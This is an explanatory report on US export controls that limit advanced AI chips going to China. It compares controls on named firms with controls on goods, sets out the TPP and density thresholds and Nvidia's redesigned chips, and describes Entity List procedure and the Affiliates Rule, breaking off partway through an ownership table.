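# Controls on named firms versus controls on goods for limiting dangerous AI development

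## How controls on named firms and controls on goods work

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge out of a country. Governments have long used these controls to keep rivals from getting weapons and civilian products that help make weapons. Since October 2022 the United States has also used them to slow China's work on artificial intelligence, mainly by restricting the chips that companies need in very large numbers to train the most capable AI models.

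An entity-targeted control applies because of who the other party is, usually because that party is on an official list, while an item-targeted control applies because of what the product is, usually because it meets a technical specification. The United States uses both, often for the same shipment. Its allies mostly have item-targeted controls and few entity-targeted ones. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the European Union has no export-control list of named firms and must use sanctions law to target a specific firm.

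### One shipment of chips

Suppose a distributor in California receives an order for 500 Nvidia H200s, a powerful AI chip, from a cloud-computing company in Shanghai. The distributor must follow the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers them for civilian goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Under BIS's *Part 736*, a company may trade without a licence unless the regulations state a requirement. Exporters check for one by working through the questions in BIS's *Part 732*, which cover what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A fifth question, about conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project, is not relevant to this order.

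Controls on goods depend on an item's classification number. BIS assigns one to each entry on its Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology. The H200, for example, falls under 3A090. As BIS's *Part 738* explains, the first digit gives one of ten categories (3 is electronics) and the letter gives one of five product groups (A is equipment and components). The remaining digits distinguish entries from one another and generally indicate why BIS controls the item, such as for national security or missile technology. Performance thresholds determine whether an AI chip falls under 3A090. Items that are subject to the EAR but not described by any entry are classified as EAR99, which the guidance page *Commerce Control List (CCL)* describes as generally low-technology consumer goods.

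Whether an item needs a licence depends on its destination as well as its classification. For most entries, the exporter checks the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons for control in which an "X" means that the exporter needs a licence. In a BIS example, a hypothetical item bound for Chad is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X only for national security, but one X is enough to require a licence. Exporters don't use the chart for the AI chips, because the regulations name the destinations directly. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November 2026 those destinations have been three groups of countries, China among them, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The distributor therefore needs a licence to ship the chips to Shanghai,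 regardless of who the customer is.

The review policy determines how BIS treats the application. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise, which seldom happens. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each sale on its facts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China, subject to conditions. For example, the exporter must show that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before export. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A presumption of denial therefore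 also prevents some sales by discouraging companies from applying, and refusal figures do not include those sales.

Oddly, under the same rule, the presumption of denial would still apply if the Shanghai company asked for the chips at its subsidiary in Frankfurt, because BIS kept it for users elsewhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China. The H200 control therefore targets an item but also depends on who the buyer is.

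### Lists of names

To establish who will receive the item, the distributor has to check the recipient's name against lists, the most important of which is BIS's Entity List. Under the current regulation, BIS may list people, companies and institutions that it reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides whom to list. Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. Exporters dealing with a listed party can use almost none of the exceptions that let them ship to others without a licence.

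*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares the Entity List with the other lists the U.S. government uses against Chinese companies. The lists differ a good deal in severity.

| List | Agency | Consequence for a named party |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | Exporters need a licence, in practice for every item subject to the EAR |
| Military End-User List | BIS | Exporters need a licence for specified items only |
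| Unverified List | BIS | Exporters cannot use licence exceptions; a party that refuses an inspection for 60 days faces the Entity List |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list | Treasury | The party loses access to its US assets and to dollar transactions |

The SDN list imposes financial sanctions that reach much further than trade in goods. But the Treasury has used it against Chinese firms mostly over their dealings with countries such as Iran, North Korea and Russia, which is why Albertson and colleagues left it out of their study. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, distinguishes the agencies in much the same way, with the Treasury's regime centred on the parties to a transaction and the Commerce Control List on the goods.

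### Uses, services and goods made abroad

A third type, the end-use control, applies because of what the item will be used for, if the seller knows or should know that use. It can cover goods that are not on any control list. An ordinary vacuum pump, for example, may need no licence when sold to a Chinese university but need one when sold to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. According to CSIS, US end-use controls covered only cases involving weapons of mass destruction until October 2022, when BIS added the production of advanced semiconductors in China.

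BIS also restricted services by requiring Americans to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when no controlled product changed hands. Steinfeld reports in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that within days US equipment suppliers had stopped installing machines and pulled their workers out of Chinese factories.

Companies outside the United States make many of the world's chips and much of the machinery for producing them, so these controls would leave a large gap if they stopped at the US border. The main way to close it is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a US licence for export to China even if it never passes through the United States.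 A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a small share of controlled US parts.

BIS has applied the rule to both named firms and goods. In August 2020 it wrote a version for a single company, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei, which it had listed the year before. Other versions apply to a class of goods. Steinfeld counts eight versions as of 2025, most of them written after 2018. CSIS observes that under the December 2024 version for chipmaking tools, a chip made on American machines counts as American, which covers practically every chip in the world.

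### How the types combine

BIS describes controls based on the Commerce Control List as limited to the items on the list and to particular destinations. Prohibitions on end users and end uses apply to all items subject to the EAR unless the regulations specify otherwise. Listing a firm therefore restricts a wider range of goods than an item-targeted control does, but for fewer buyers. An item-targeted control that covers every buyer in a country, listed or not, is a countrywide control, and the chip restrictions on China are the leading example.

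More than one type of control can apply to the same sale. If the Shanghai company is on the Entity List, the distributor still files one application, but BIS's *Entity List* guidance says that officials will review it under every applicable policy and deny it if any of those policies requires denial. The January 2026 rule also requires the exporter to certify that no end-user or end-use control prohibits the sale.

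A listing can also set stricter rules for some goods than for others, based on a technical specification. When BIS listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below (a label for the more advanced manufacturing processes). Such entries are the exception. Albertson and colleagues found that listings in practice cover all items subject to the EAR and that the vast majority of Chinese firms on the list face a presumption of denial.

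### From goods to names and back

For most of the Cold War, the United States restricted exports by type of good and country of destination, with little regard to which firm was buying. It did this under the Export Control Act of 1949 and later regulations, and coordinated its lists with allies through a committee called CoCom. Controls shrank when the Cold War ended. BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. According to Albertson and colleagues, the list began with four firms. It now has 3,313 entries across 88 countries, including 1,097 in China. Most of that growth is recent. Before 2018 BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year, and since then it has averaged 140. Listings appealed partly because they let the United States put pressure on China without cutting off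 trade with the whole country. In October 2022 BIS returned to controls by type of good and destination for high-end AI chips, barring their sale to any entity operating in China. It also kept listing firms, and according to CSIS, each later update of the chip controls came with new Chinese entries on the Entity List.

### Two routes of escape

A listed firm can get around its listing by having another company buy the same product. It can order through an unlisted subsidiary, move its business into a new company, or pay a trader in another country to place the order. BIS's Affiliates Rule would close the first option by extending a listing to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027.

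Setting up a new company does not get around a countrywide control, because a new company in Shanghai faces the same licence requirement as the old one. To avoid the control, the buyer has to change what it buys or where the goods go. It can order a chip that falls just short of the controlled specification, or have the controlled chip delivered to a country for which no licence is required. It can also leave the chips abroad and rent time on them, though BIS restricted this kind of rental in November 2026.

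A buyer can get around controls on named firms cheaply and without help by registering a new company, but can get around controls on goods with a chip just under the threshold only if some designer finds that chip worth making. Diverting a shipment through a third country often requires a front company too, because someone there has to pose as the real customer. An inspector who is good at finding front companies is therefore useful for enforcing both kinds of control.

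A target can escape a control through its own actions, but a control can also fail because the government defined it too narrowly or too broadly.

A listing covers too much when it stops harmless goods. BIS gives the example of an entry that covers all items subject to the EAR. An exporter then needs a licence to send the firm even an EAR99 item that anyone else in the country could receive without one, such as an American office chair. A listing covers too little when the name is wrong or missing. BIS has met this problem often enough to start listing addresses. It can publish an address alone when several listed parties share it, or when BIS does not know the name of the company there. The licence requirement then applies to everyone who uses the address, including unidentified buyers and innocent tenants.

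Controls on goods can cover too little, and the October 2022 chip controls are the standard example. Nvidia kept selling Chinese customers slightly weaker chips, which BIS judged to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS widened the controls a year later. According to CSIS, the Chinese company DeepSeek used one of the chips that had been legal in the meantime to train R1, the model whose performance startled investors in early 2025.

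The newest rule makes the opposite error of restricting harmless buyers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because someone there might pass them on. Even a Brazilian hospital with no connection to China now needs a licence. BIS reduced this problem by exempting buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that exporters report the sales. The Frankfurt subsidiary was subject to a similar test, but in its case the result was a restriction instead of an exemption. A headquarters test means BIS doesn't have to name each company, but BIS still has to know who really owns the buyer, and a front company can hide that under either a headquarters test or a list.

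## Defining the controlled good: thresholds, redesigned chips and updates

If officials define a good well, an exporter can apply the control without knowing who owns the buyer. Writing the definition is difficult because the drafters have to choose a property that exporters can measure and that tracks the danger, set a threshold for it, decide which related products and services to include, and plan for the threshold to become outdated. BIS has been doing this for AI chips since October 2022. Nvidia designed new chips to get around the early definitions, which makes it fairly easy to see which choices failed.

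### Choosing what to measure

BIS wanted to limit China's use of AI for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The same chip can train a model that picks targets or one that reads X-rays, so BIS used performance as a stand-in for danger. Training a large model takes far more multiplications than one chip can do in a reasonable time, so developers split the work among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. A chip is therefore less useful for training if it calculates slowly, or if it calculates fast but exchanges data slowly.

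BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export to China any chip that had both a data link to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and a computing power score of at least 4,800. Exporters calculated the score by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip is handling). BIS evidently wrote this definition around the A100, then Nvidia's most widely used AI chip. Nvidia's datasheet lists a link of exactly 600 GB/s for the A100, and the chip's score comes to 4,992.

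The drafters closed one loophole by applying the limit to chips that have the link speed "or are programmable to have" it, so Nvidia could not comply with a software setting that the buyer could undo. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a designer could avoid the requirement by choosing whichever threshold was easier to fall below, and Nvidia chose link speed. In November 2022, a month after the rule, it announced the A800, which kept all of the A100's computing power but had its link cut to 400 GB/s (a figure from the hardware site Guru3D). The H800, a similar version of the newer and much faster H100, followed in March 2023.

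The H800's slower link was a modest handicap. DeepSeek trained V3, the model from which it made R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months, organising the computation so that the chips sent each other less data. Link speed matters for training, but engineers can partly make up for a slow link in software, so link speed is a poor basis for a control.

### Total processing performance and performance density

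In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the definition, as the National Law Review noted at the time, and based the control on computing power alone. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) renamed the old score total processing performance (TPP) and tidied up the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles this number because datasheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice an exporter can multiply the datasheet's figure by the bit length.

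For the A100, Nvidia lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations, 624 trillion, so the product is the same. Multiplying by the bit length therefore prevents a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting a different number format. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

Nvidia's specifications list the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but according to a footnote, that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. BIS counts only performance without the shortcut, which is half as much, or 989.5 trillion. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,832.

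The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". For example, three chips that each had a TPP of 1,700 on 280 square millimetres of silicon would together have more computing power than an A100, yet each would be far below the 4,800 threshold. Each chip's performance density would be 6.1, about the same as the A100's, which indicates equally advanced technology. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by attaching cheap silicon of an older type.

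The rule combined the two measures into two tiers:

| Tier | A chip belongs to it if |
|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | TPP is 4,800 or more; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | TPP is from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density is from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

Exporters needed a licence to send upper-tier data-centre chips to China, with a presumption of denial. They could send lower-tier ones without a licence if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days.

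The calculation uses die areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100, from Nvidia, and 814 for the H100 and H200, from a comparison by the hardware site Wccftech. For the H20, which Nvidia designed in response to this rule, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* reports 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. It also reports that the H20 has only 78 of the 144 processor blocks in the H100's design active. This suggests that the H20 is an H100 with much of the silicon switched off, so the table assumes it has the H100's die area.

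| Chip | Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | October 2023 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Upper tier |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | Upper tier |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 (assumed) | 2.91 | Outside both tiers |

The H100 and H200 have the same peak computing power and area, so they get the same result. The H800 does too, because its slower link no longer matters. The A800 is in the upper tier along with the A100.

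The H20 narrowly misses the lower tier. At its density, a TPP of 2,400, just 1.4 percent higher, would have put it there. So would fitting the same computing power on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, which would have raised its density above 3.2. BIS meant the density threshold to catch small, efficient chips, but the formula also gives manufacturers an incentive to leave part of a big chip unused.

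The thresholds also leave a gap at the bottom, because a chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside both tiers however dense it is. At the H200's density, a chip just under that limit would need only about 82 square millimetres, and ten of them would in principle match an H200. Connecting ten times as many chips is expensive and wastes some of their performance, which is presumably why BIS tolerated the gap.

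With link speed no longer in the definition, Nvidia had no reason to limit it. Guru3D lists 900 GB/s for the H20, more than double the A800's speed and the same as the H200's. Within a year, Nvidia went from selling China chips with full computing power and a slow link to planning one with little computing power and a fast link. The specifications were public by November 2023, within weeks of the rule. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* reported that mass production would begin six to eight months after the rule.

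### Servers, gaming cards and rented time

Exporters mostly ship AI chips inside other products, which can have different classification numbers from the chips. A server that encrypts data is one example. The 2022 rule covered computers containing the chips, along with the software and technical knowledge for making them. It also covered anything else on the Commerce Control List that matched the chips' performance, and exporters had to work out what that included. One commenter told BIS that the new rules affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items, each of which somebody had to check. In 2023 BIS replaced the catch-all with a new paragraph in each of nine classification numbers, so exporters can look up a product and see whether the chip control applies.

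To keep ordinary electronics out of the control, BIS also exempted chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". This spares most gaming graphics cards, but it lets some useful computing power through, since a buyer can put gaming cards in a data centre. It also makes the control depend partly on how the seller markets the product, so two chips with identical silicon can have different legal status if only one is marketed for data centres.

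Services were the largest omission. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could send their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and asked cloud companies for their views. The November 2026 restriction came three years later.

### From the H20 to the H200

BIS revised the upper tier again in January 2025, but the H20 remained below the thresholds. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales anyway by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence. The requirement covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which was in the published definition. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

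On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Exporters still need a licence for chips at or above the lower thresholds, so the higher limits determine only which applications have a realistic chance of approval.

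Nvidia's H200 is well inside both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl, puts the TPP of AMD's MI325X at 20,800, one percent under the limit. This time the government had fitted the threshold to existing products. Redesign would not help a manufacturer much, because BIS restricted the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. A new chip with a TPP of 20,900 would therefore still face a presumption of denial, despite being under the limit. Applicants must also explain any change to a chip's specifications since launch.

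| US action | Chip that followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | A800, announced November 2022 | 1 month |
| October 2022 rule | H800, announced March 2023 | 5 months |
| October 2023 rule | H20, production planned for the second quarter of 2024 | 6 to 8 months |
| January 2026 rule | H200, an existing chip, first delivered August 2026 | 7 months |

BIS moved more slowly than Nvidia. BIS took a year to stop sales of the A800 and H800, and the government took 18 months after the October 2023 rule to stop sales of the H20, so the A800 and H20 were each on the market for roughly a year.

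The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. But in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few of the chips had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, came in August, after the Chinese government had approved them under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

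These dates limit what anyone can learn from 2026 about models trained on H200s that China bought legally. A developer that received its first chips in August has had about three months to install them and train a model. DeepSeek's use of the H800 therefore remains the best evidence of what a legal chip can do. The H800 had full computing power, so this evidence does not show that a developer could have done the same with H20s, but it does show how small a cluster can be enough. An allowance of 100,000 H200s is almost 50 times the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3, and each H200 has about the same peak computing power as an H800.

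### Why a threshold goes out of date

A fixed threshold becomes stricter as chips improve. When BIS chose a TPP of 4,800, it was just below that of Nvidia's standard product, the A100. The A100 has 54 billion transistors, and Wccftech's comparison gives 208 billion for Nvidia's later B200. A buyer who can get only what was legal in 2022 falls further behind each year. Ordinary products also improve until they reach the threshold, so the control begins to cover goods that nobody meant to restrict. BIS expected this and gave it as the reason for exempting chips that are not for data centres.

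A limit on each chip's performance does not limit how many chips a company can buy, so a developer can cluster permitted chips to match restricted ones. By TPP, it takes 6.7 H20s to match one H200. The H20 draws up to 400 watts and the H200 up to 700, so the equivalent group of H20s needs about 3.8 times as much electricity, as well as more buildings and cables. A well-funded developer can pay for these, so the threshold makes a given amount of computing more expensive but does not cap the total.

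One BIS control applies to whole clusters. Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence for items they know will go into a Chinese "supercomputer", which BIS defines as a system that can do 100,000 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, or 200,000 trillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a room 20 metres square with a 3-metre ceiling. The H20 does 44 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, so about 4,500 of them in such a room would qualify, even though each chip is below the chip thresholds. This definition matches the danger more closely than those thresholds do, but it is much harder to apply. One commenter pointed out that the owner of a smaller computer can later add equipment from another supplier and pass the limit without the original exporter finding out.

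Progress in algorithms is harder still to deal with. If, for illustration, better training methods halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, a developer would need one-sixteenth as much after four years. To keep that model equally difficult to train, BIS would have to lower its threshold from 4,800 to 300, roughly the performance of the AI processor in a new laptop. No government could enforce a licence requirement at that level. Lowering the chip threshold can therefore compensate for only a few years of better algorithms, after which a government has to limit something else, such as the total quantity of chips or the models themselves.

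A threshold can also become outdated because the property it measures stops tracking the danger. TPP is a reasonable guide to how fast a chip can train a model on existing text, but a worse guide to how fast it can run one. To produce each new word, the chip has to read much of the model from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. The H20 has 15 percent of the H200's TPP but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth (4.0 against 4.8 terabytes per second). In newer training methods, the model writes many answers and learns from the good ones, so a chip that runs models well is increasingly useful for improving them. The published thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth when Nvidia designed the H20, but the licence requirement of April 2025 and the January 2026 rule both took it into account.

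### Fixed numbers or moving ones

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that it is easy to comply with. An exporter can classify a chip from a brochure, since BIS accepts the highest performance the manufacturer claims, and the answer is the same for every shipment. A capability-based control would instead cover, for example, any chip useful for training frontier models. Designers would have no number to stay under, but exporters would have to guess what BIS considers useful. Commenters found even the numerical thresholds of 2022 hard to follow. One warned that smaller companies would refuse legitimate orders to be safe, and a vaguer standard would surely lead to more refusals.

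A redesigned chip shows that a control has failed only if the chip keeps what made the original dangerous. The A800 had a third less link speed than the A100 but the same computing power, so BIS had gained very little. The H20, at 2,368, falls just under the threshold of 2,400, and seems to support the usual objection that a fixed threshold lets designers know exactly what to build. But it has 85 percent less computing power than the H100. If BIS had set 2,400 as the level it could accept, the control worked as intended, and the mistake was to leave out memory bandwidth.

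The H20 episode of 2025 is the nearest thing to a test of control by judgement. Officials decided that a chip within the legal thresholds was too capable, and discretion let them stop it at once, without waiting for a new definition. The drawback was that when they allowed it again three months later, there was no published standard to hold them to. Neither Nvidia nor its customers could have predicted either decision from the regulations.

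Regular revision seems a sensible compromise, but its main difficulty is timing. BIS argues that it can't give much warning, because Chinese buyers would have stockpiled parts and equipment if it had delayed the October 2022 rule by six months. A fixed calendar would create the same incentive before every expected tightening. BIS has instead published rules that take effect quickly and invited comments afterwards. It received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and answered them a year later, in the same document that closed the gap. An annual cycle is too slow when a competent designer needs between one and eight months to redesign a chip.

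It is also unclear whether a revision should raise or lower the threshold, because that depends on the purpose of the control. The threshold should rise as American chips improve if the purpose is to keep China a certain distance behind the United States, but it should fall as algorithms improve if the purpose is to prevent anyone from training a model above some level of danger. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Kessler as saying of the January 2026 rule that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". The rule raised the threshold, which makes sense only for the first purpose. Its cap on quantity also fits only that purpose, because it is a share of American sales. If those sales double, so does the number of chips that may go to China, however dangerous the models have become.

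Some critics doubt that any threshold will last, because buyers can turn to other suppliers. In 2022, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American chips. James found in August 2026 that Chinese chips had taken over the Chinese market and that the H200 had probably arrived too late for Nvidia. That fits the warning, but American controls are not the only explanation, because the Chinese government was also promoting its own chip industry and limiting imports.

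The 2023 notification requirement seems the most useful of these devices to build on. It covered a range of chips between those that needed a licence and those that did not, and gave officials 25 days to examine each new product before export. Nvidia avoided it by designing the H20 to fall below that range. BIS could prevent this by requiring notification for any new data-centre chip that a company plans to sell in China, whatever its TPP. Exporters would still have a clear threshold for deciding whether they need a licence, and BIS would learn about new chips like the H20 before they first shipped.

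## Listing a firm and reaching the companies it owns

An exporter can work out a chip's legal status from its datasheet, but a buyer's status depends on whether officials have investigated the firm, agreed that it is a risk and published its name. Meanwhile, the firm can register new, unlisted companies, and for most of the Entity List's history, listing a firm has not restricted purchases by the companies it owns.

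### From proposal to published entry

The End-User Review Committee decides whom to list. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a firm by writing to the chair, who comes from Commerce. The committee votes within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless every agency agrees to wait, and can add a name by majority vote. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher committees in turn and then to the President. A tied vote also sends the matter to the next level.

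Removing or modifying an entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single agency can block a removal, although it cannot block a new listing in the committee. It can also block a change that would make an existing entry stricter, which means the committee can restrict a new firm more easily than it can tighten the terms for one already listed.

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires the reasonable belief that justifies a listing to be "based on specific and articulable facts". The belief can concern a firm's past or present activities, or future risks. The regulation's examples include supporting terrorists, supplying weapons and obstructing an inspection of how a buyer is using American goods. BIS can also list a firm because the firm's own government blocks such inspections. It can list a firm that has neither broken US export rules nor handled any American product,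 but it cannot use this section to list a US company.

The committee must name the section of the regulations that justifies each listing. The published entry gives the licence terms and any known aliases and addresses. BIS does not have to announce a listing in advance or invite comments on it.

BIS can also privately tell an individual exporter that sales to a certain buyer need a licence because the buyer may be a front for a listed firm. It can do this by telephone if written notice follows within two working days. This is much faster than a listing, but it binds only the exporters that BIS contacts, so the buyer can try another supplier.

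### The 140 additions of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS added 140 companies and institutions to the list, nearly all of them in China's chip industry. Of these, 136 were in China, two in South Korea and one each in Japan and Singapore. The listings took effect the same day, although goods already on their way to a port could still go through if they arrived within a month. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) gives the reasons by group:

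| Published reason | Number listed |
|---|---|
| Helping to develop or make chips for military use | 110 |
| Risk of helping Huawei towards Chinese production of advanced chips | 10 |
| Developing lithography (chip-printing) technology with plants that make military chips | 7 |
| Risk of diverting American goods to listed parties | 4 |
| Helping China buy foreign chip companies in order to move them there | 3 |
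| Other support for advanced chip production, or a risk of it | 6 |

BIS justified the first 110 of the 140 listings in one sentence. The group includes toolmakers, software companies and several suppliers of industrial gases, and BIS published no facts about any individual company. The committee may well have had such facts, since the legal standard requires them, but nobody outside the government can check how strong they were. For 15 of the 140, BIS cited only a risk as its published reason.

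The consequences varied much less than the reasons. All 140 need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and 137 face a presumption of denial with no exceptions. BIS expected the rule to add about 200 licence applications a year.

The same rule extended the presumption of denial for SMIC from items for the most advanced chips to everything subject to the EAR. The exception was items for making 200-millimetre wafers, an older and smaller size, at plants built for them.

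### Footnotes for foreign-made goods

A basic listing leaves out many goods made abroad, because they are not subject to the EAR in the first place. BIS can bring some of them in by adding a footnote to the firm's entry. Each footnote applies its own version of the foreign direct product rule, and BIS currently uses four:

| Footnote | Main targets | Foreign-made goods it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Huawei and its affiliates | Goods made with specified US technology, software or plant equipment |
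| 3 | Military buyers and their suppliers in Russia and Belarus | Goods under a separate rule for those two countries |
| 4 | Chinese supercomputing organisations | Any item made with specified US electronics, computing or telecoms technology |
| 5 | Producers of advanced chips in China | Specified chipmaking equipment, depending on where it ships from and who ships it |

Suppose a Malaysian company uses American technology to build an etching machine and sells it to a Chinese chip plant. A basic listing of the plant might not affect the sale, but if the plant's entry has footnote 5, the Malaysian company may need a US licence. In December 2024 BIS applied that footnote to nine of the new entries and seven existing ones, including SMIC's.

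Footnote 4 can also affect sales to other companies. According to BIS's table of foreign direct product rules, it covers a foreign-made item that the seller knows will go into a part or equipment the listed firm has ordered, even if another company is building it. A component supplier may therefore need to know who its customer is selling to.

### Free to buy unless named

Until September 2025, a listing covered the named company and any part of it that was not "legally distinct". This included branches but not separately incorporated subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones. The same standard applies again while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), updated on the day the suspension began, confirms that a listing does not in itself apply to a firm's subsidiaries, parents or sister companies. However, an unlisted company probably breaks the rules if it acts as an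 agent, front or shell for the listed one.

A listed drone maker might wholly own a subsidiary that makes batteries. The subsidiary may buy American test equipment for its own factory, even though its profits go to the parent, but it may not buy the same equipment and pass it on to the parent. An exporter therefore has to predict where the goods will end up, which is much harder than looking up who owns the buyer.

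The old standard also left a gap for a listed firm's offices in other countries. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese firm that is listed under China and has a sales office in Malaysia. The listing did not cover that office unless BIS listed the office too or the exporter had information that the goods were for the Chinese firm.

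BIS dealt with subsidiaries by naming them one at a time. The December 2024 additions include nine companies whose names contain Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, and eleven whose names contain Skyverse, which makes inspection tools. These two corporate families account for one in seven of the new entries. BIS has to find each subsidiary and submit it to the committee, and it can't name a company that doesn't exist yet.

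Two Chinese AI companies gained new subsidiaries after they were listed. BIS listed Biren, a designer of AI chips, in October 2023 along with more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries. Kharon, a firm that researches corporate ownership for companies that have to comply with sanctions, found that two more subsidiaries were formed after the listing and that neither was under any US restriction a year and a half later. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers of language models, set up a wholly owned subsidiary barely five weeks after its own listing. The new company has the equivalent of $63 million in capital and a licence to develop AI software.

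Kharon presents these cases as a risk of diversion. Companies also form subsidiaries for ordinary reasons, and the timing alone proves little. Zhipu's new subsidiary still needs a licence for H200s, but it can buy much ordinary equipment and software without the licence its parent would need.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Treasury closed this gap in its own sanctions long ago. It treats a company as sanctioned, even if it has not named the company, when one or more sanctioned parties own a combined 50 percent or more of it, directly or through other companies. BIS copied this test in the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule covered companies owned by parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or certain parts of the Treasury's SDN list.

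The Wire China, a news magazine, estimated from corporate records that the rule added more than 20,000 companies, about six times the number of entries on the Entity List today. BIS did not name the companies, and it warned exporters that the government's combined screening list would no longer include everyone the Entity List restrictions covered.

The rule was in force for six weeks. On 30 October 2025 the United States announced a one-year pause as part of a trade truce with China, which suspended its own new export controls in return. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put the pause into effect on 10 November and set the rule to return automatically a year later. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signalled an extension in September 2026, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China. BIS extended the pause in November, days before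 the rule was due to return. As of early December 2026, the rule will return on 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

### Counting the shares

Suppose BIS has listed two firms, A and B. They own stakes in companies that are not on any list, and all the other shareholders are unlisted too. This is how the Affiliates Rule would apply if it were in force:

| Company | Owners | Stake held by restricted owners | Listed firms' economic share | Restricted? |
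|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A 30%, B 25%, others 45% | 55% | 55% | Yes |
| D | C 50%, others 50% | 50% | 27.5% | Yes |
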